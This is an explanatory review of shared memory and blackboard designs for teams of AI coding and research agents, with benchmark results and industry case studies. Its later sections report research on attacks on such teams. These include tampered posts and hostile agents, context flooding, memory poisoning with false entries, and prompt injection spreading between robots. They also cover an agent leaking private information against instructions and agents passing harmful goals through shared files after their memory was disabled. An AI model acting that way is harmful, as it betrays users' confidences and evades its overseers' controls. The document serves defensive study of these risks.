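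The table shows results with Claude Opus 5.5 on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which agents solve by typing commands into a computer.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 81.7% | 131 | $20.31 |
| One agent directing helpers | 80.0% | 139 | $30.88 |
| DeLM, two agents | 93.3% | 65 | $17.91 |
| DeLM, four agents | 89.2% | 53 | $29.98 |

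With GPT-6-Astra, two DeLM agents raised accuracy from 71.7% to 85.0%, but the cost rose from $9.01 to $13.65. The accuracy gains are uncertain because there were only ten tasks, each run three times, and the GPT-6-Astra results varied widely between runs. The speed gains are clearer. DeLM's agents probably avoided the 45% limit because each had a full working session, whereas earlier teams divided one agent's steps among their members.

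Mao and colleagues then removed one feature at a time from the team of two. With all its features and Claude Opus 5.5, the team was 2.02 times as fast as one agent. When agents could post only after finishing a task, the team was slower than one agent, at 0.93 times its speed. The figure was 0.82 when neither agent could see what the other was working on, and 1.03 when direct messages replaced the shared log.

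Early posts in Hearsay-II did harm because other knowledge sources built on unreliable guesses. DeLM's agents, by contrast, often share something the receiver can test. In one task, an agent posted a record-matching program as soon as it ran, before adjusting its settings. A second agent used the program's output to develop the next step without waiting for the final version. Agents also picked up corrections. In 80% of agent runs, the agent imported a newer version of a file it had already taken from the log.

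Larger teams share more mistakes as well. Mao and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of four agents on these tasks to each agent building less of its own solution, so one faulty part can end up in several solutions. Reading also takes a larger share of the total cost. On Terminal-Bench, that share rose from 1.9% with two agents to 3.7% with four for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 9.2% to 17.7% for GPT-6-Astra.

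## Shared stores in working agent teams and how they fail, 2025 to 2026

In 2026 several companies published accounts of agent teams that spent days or weeks on one large program or one proof. None repeated its project without the shared store, so the accounts cannot show how much a store helped. They are better evidence of failures, because an engineer can see twenty agents waiting for one file without a comparison run. The companies also sell AI models, tools or consulting, so they have more reason to write about projects that succeeded.

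### A blackboard nobody planned

*An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes how Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, put ten engineers in a room in Barcelona to find out how fast they could build software if they relied heavily on coding agents. The engineers had to build the kind of system an airline uses when an aircraft develops a fault or a crew member falls ill. Such a system works out which flights to cancel, which planes to swap and which passengers need hotels. They used a simulated airline and finished in four days.

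All the agents worked in one repository, a shared store that holds a project's code and the history of every change. So many agents were changing the code at once that the automatic builds had problems, so the engineers told the agents to record their changes constantly, combine them with everyone else's latest work and send the result to the repository.

They had also told each agent to write a plan tied to the numbered sections of the specification and to keep the plan in the repository. Agents updated their plans as they worked, and the constant commits (recorded changes) carried these updates to all the other agents along with the code.

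One agent was writing the evaluator, which checks whether a proposed recovery plan breaks any of the airline's rules. Another was writing the search program, which looks for recovery plans and needs the evaluator to judge them. Both agents' work plans included notes on where the two parts would have to connect. The engineers noticed that the agents had begun to coordinate through these notes. When one agent marked a line of a work plan as in progress, the other left it alone. When the first agent finished, the other saw that it could proceed and found notes on how the work had been done.

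The engineers then used this deliberately. On their instructions, the agent working on the evaluator watched the repository for a cost model that a colleague's agent was writing, and connected it to the evaluator when it arrived.

The frequent updates this arrangement depended on overloaded the system that builds and tests each change. The engineers switched to sending changes only when a larger piece of work was complete, so the agents stopped getting regular progress reports. Edwards-Alexander concludes that agents need a channel separate from the code repository. Every code change triggers a round of tests, while a progress note is quick to read and cannot break a build, so a rate that suits code is too slow for notes. Thoughtworks did not measure the effect of losing the regular reports, but it may have been large, since Mao and colleagues' team of two agents became slower than a single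 agent when it could post only finished work.

Edwards-Alexander traced the behaviour to a single prompt but doubts he could reliably reproduce it. Others are now building such channels on purpose. Google's product documentation page *Swarm (/swarm)* describes named agents that split a task and coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work. In a Hacker News discussion of the Thoughtworks article, a commenter quotes plans for Talwrn, a tool that would add a blackboard for agents to any software project.

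### Twenty agents and one file

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had set out to build a shared store from the start. Its engineer Wilson Lin wanted a team of agents to write a web browser. In the first version of the team, all the agents had equal status and shared one file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time.

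Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock on their shared file too long or forgot to release it. Some crashed while holding it, and others changed the file without acquiring it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

If each agent needs a lock for a fraction f of the time a task takes, the team cannot work faster than 1/f agents, however many it has. For a team limited to the speed of 2.5 agents, f would be 0.4, so each agent would hold the lock for 40% of its task. Locks had also limited the parallel version of Hearsay-II, but its knowledge sources at least released them when they finished. Lin adds in his second account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, that more instructions about locking did not help.

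The team next let agents read the file freely and rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents were still confused about how to coordinate, and they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. The file showed which tasks were free, but no agent was responsible for the hard ones.

Lin's final design has planners and workers. A planner is responsible for the whole goal or one part of it, creates tasks and can appoint planners below it. A worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and does not communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends one report to the planner that requested the task, including any concerns and unexpected findings. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour and ran for a week without human intervention. The browser mostly worked, though Lin says Cursor never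 intended it for outside use.

Cursor's workers therefore share much less than the agents in Mao and colleagues' system, which did best when its agents posted early to a common log. Team size may be one reason, since an early post has one other reader in a team of two but hundreds in a team like Cursor's. Lin also revised the agents' instructions during the project, so the new roles may not explain all of the improvement.

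### One file for each task

At Anthropic, Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code written in the language C into instructions a computer can run. The agents had no coordinator and sent one another no messages. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, explains how they divided the work:

1. An agent claims a task by adding a small text file, named after the task, to a shared folder.
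2. If two agents claim the same task, Git, the program that manages the repository, forces the second to choose another.
3. The agent does the work, combines it with the others' changes, sends the result to the repository and deletes its claim.

This has the same effect as removing a tuple in Linda. Carlini's agents conflicted only when they wanted the same task, while Cursor's agents had to wait for one file whatever their task. Carlini's agents also didn't have to understand locking, because Git rejected the second claim. These differences probably explain much of why claims worked for Carlini and failed for Cursor.

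The method worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could work on a different test. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which is one very large task. They all reached the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini solved this by dividing the task differently. A new test program compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with the established compiler GCC, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the result failed to run, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had handled. Each agent could then look for a different bug in different files. The agents had already had enough information about one another but, like the Minecraft teams that Kim and colleagues tested, had lacked separate things to do.

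Every session started with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep progress files up to date for their successors. Over two weeks they read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, a ratio of about 14 to 1, though most of what they read may have been code and test results rather than notes. The project cost just under $20,000 and produced a 100,000-line compiler that can compile Linux. *The Claude C Compiler*, by Willison, quotes the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who compared the program to "a competent textbook implementation". Lattner's review is independent evidence about the quality of the code, but it cannot show whether coordinating the agents differently would have produced better code.

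### Ten thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026 a team of about 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI's account, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), describes messages between agents but does not say whether they had a shared store.

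OpenAI divided its agents into groups, gave the groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. Agents could communicate within their group. The researchers later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that found the proof had received such prompts. The researchers had also given the agents the solution to a related problem, the breakdown of the Euler equations for frictionless fluids. Nearly 100 agents had found that solution in about 50 hours.

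The agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. They sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. Each of the 10,000 agents sent an average of 270 messages, or about three an hour. If every message had gone to the whole team, each agent would have had to read eight or nine a second, so most messages probably reached only a small part of the team.

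The occasional digests spared the groups from reading one another's messages, but any insight that Codex left out would have stayed within the group that had it. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a differently organised team, so nobody can tell how much of that paid for useful communication.

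### Entries that are out of date or contradict each other

Researchers have measured some failures of shared stores more directly. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service for groups of agents. Some of the researchers work for Caura.ai, a company involved in the service, but they report its faults as well as its successes.

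In a timing test, all eight new entries appeared in the first search after the service had confirmed them, with a median delay of 0.83 seconds. But in 3 of 120 cases, a member of the writer's own group had not found the new entry after 30 seconds, because the search ranked similar entries above it.

The researchers also posted pairs of contradictory statements, such as two different regions for the same computer service. MemClaw is supposed to mark the older statement as outdated, and it did so within about six seconds in all 90 cases where it had accepted both.

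However, MemClaw rejected 206 of the 400 statements before it could compare them. A duplicate filter checks each entry first, and "the service runs in region A" looks almost the same as "the service runs in region B". The filter can therefore reject a correction as a duplicate and leave the outdated entry in place. Margalit and colleagues could not determine how many rejections happened this way, because their test sentences were also repetitive. The write gate in *Learning What to Retain*, which favours records that differ from what the memory already holds, might make the same mistake.

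An entry can also change while an agent is working from it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, lists stale results among the errors that arise when agents write to a shared store at the same time. Language models are especially prone to stale results because they may work for minutes between reading an entry and writing a result based on it. In Hearsay-II, a knowledge source that had read an outdated entry usually ran again when the entry changed. A coding agent will not respond to the change unless its designer has given it a trigger or told it to check.

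### Wrong and hostile entries

*Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) is a blackboard testbed for studying attacks on agent teams. In the main test, ten GPT-4.1-mini agents, each with private preferences, had to schedule meetings. Groups of agents discussed the times on shared boards where they could add posts but not delete them. Schedules were scored from 0 (the worst possible) to 100 (the best possible).

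| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| No attack | 81.8 |
| One agent works against the team | 81.7 |
| An outsider tampers with posts once | 80.8 |
| An outsider tampers with posts twice | 80.6 |
| An outsider tampers with posts three times | 79.1 |

Nakamura and colleagues write that one hostile agent is enough to misalign the entire system, but in this test a single hostile agent lowered the score by only 0.1 points. Even the largest drop, 2.7 points, is smaller than the variation between runs, and they describe the effect as weak. The agents may have resisted bad posts because each could check a proposed time against its own preferences, a protection that an agent with no information of its own would not have.

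Two other attacks were more effective than misleading posts and succeeded every time. In one, an agent revealed private information that another agent had given it, despite instructions not to. In the other, an attacker filled the agents' contexts with more text than the model could accept, which caused an error in all 30 runs. This attack used only a fraction of the tokens that the meeting task required.

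False entries can do more harm in a store that persists between tasks. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added ordinary false sentences to an established memory benchmark. The sentences contained no hidden instructions, which are what most defences for language models look for. An agent that accepts such a sentence once may retrieve it in every later session on the same subject.

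An accurate entry can still mislead later readers. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, studied agents whose evaluator preferred long answers. The agents wrote longer answers, records of their work went into a shared memory, and later agents that consulted those records also wrote longer answers. This happened even when the program that condensed the records made no mistakes. A second bias, in favour of authority, did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs, so the danger depends on the kind of bias.

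Liu detected the length bias spreading when as few as 20% of the records were contaminated and observed no safe level. That leaves open whether one bad record among thousands would matter. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, describe unintentional contamination between people who use the same agents. For example, one person's note to round all prices to the nearest euro could spoil another person's accounts if the agent applies it there too.

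### Labels and permissions

The usual first remedy is provenance, a record of where each entry came from. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that the record show which agent introduced an unsupported claim, which agent failed to check it and which message passed it on. The record should also link each entry to the ones it relies on. If a report that a bridge is closed turns out to be false, deleting it is not enough, because three delivery routes may already depend on it.

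Such records are practical to keep. Margalit and colleagues created 50 chains of four entries, with each entry based on the one before, and MemClaw reproduced every chain with the correct authors. They did not test whether agents make better decisions when they can see this information.

Using provenance to rank entries is more difficult. Suppose a memory scores each entry by how closely it matches the question and adds a bonus w if the author is trusted. A trusted entry scores 0.70 before the bonus, a true entry from an unknown author scores 0.80, and a false entry that an attacker has worded to match the question scores 0.85. The trusted entry outranks the false one only if w is more than 0.15, but any w above 0.10 also puts it ahead of the true entry from the unknown author.

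*Utility Under Attack* reports that, at the match scores measured, any bonus of this kind large enough to stop an attacker also shuts out unknown authors almost entirely, because an attacker can improve a match by about as much as ordinary entries differ from one another. Provenance may still help people trace and repair the damage from a false entry once they discover it.

Permissions control who can read or write an entry, and they have to apply to every way of reaching it. A fault in MemClaw let an agent with access only to its own group's entries fetch another group's entry using the entry's identifier, because the program checked only that both groups belonged to the same organisation. The operator fixed the fault a day after the measurements. In a new test, the service refused all 36 requests from agents without the wider permission and granted all 36 from agents that had it.

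Limits on writing also help, but an authorised writer can still be wrong, and many false claims got past PatchBoard's checks. Agents may also share information in other ways. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with agents instructed to pursue harmful goals. When the researchers switched off the agents' memory, some of them passed the goals on through shared files.

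Designers can also keep agents' inputs apart. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tests a team in which one call to a language model normally chooses the actions of two robots, Alice and Bob. When Alice's observations contained a hostile instruction, Bob was affected in 60% of runs in one phase and 100% in another. Giving each robot its own call stopped the spread, even though both could still read the same task lists and memory. It did not protect a robot whose own observations contained the instruction. Each figure comes from only five runs, but the result suggests that which inputs a model reads together can matter as much as what the store contains.

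### Review and expiry

A team can check entries before it shares them. Cursor at first had an integrator, an agent that controlled quality and combined the workers' changes. Work piled up because hundreds of workers relied on one integrator, so Lin removed that role. At 1,000 commits an hour, the team would need 17 reviewers to keep up if each review took one minute.

Lin also tried requiring every commit to be error-free. A single typo could then halt the whole team, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in one another's way. When Lin allowed some errors, other agents soon fixed them, and the number of errors stayed small and steady. He suggests a final round of repairs before release.

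Carlini instead added automatic tests that commits had to pass, because new features often broke old ones late in the compiler project. A program can run such tests faster than an agent can review code, and his 16 agents produced less to check than several hundred would. But Carlini reports that new features and repairs still frequently broke existing functionality as the compiler neared the limit of what the model could do.

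Tolerating errors, as Cursor does, would be riskier on a blackboard that stores facts. Faulty code often makes a build or test fail, and another agent can then repair it. A false statement about a customer or a road may cause no visible failure until someone has acted on it.

Expiry removes entries that are probably no longer useful. Lin had agents often rewrite their notes file instead of adding to the end, and a commenter on Hacker News keeps only the last lines of the agents' activity log. Neither compared the results with those from a store that keeps everything. MemClaw marks an old entry as outdated but doesn't delete it, so engineers can still see what an agent relied on at the time.

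An expiry time could also have released the tasks that Cursor's agents claimed and then abandoned. If a task usually takes 20 minutes, a 10-minute limit would often let a second agent claim it while the first was still working, and a two-hour limit could leave an abandoned task idle for nearly two hours. Agents could avoid both problems by making short claims and renewing them every few minutes. If an agent crashed, its claim would soon expire and another agent could take over the task.
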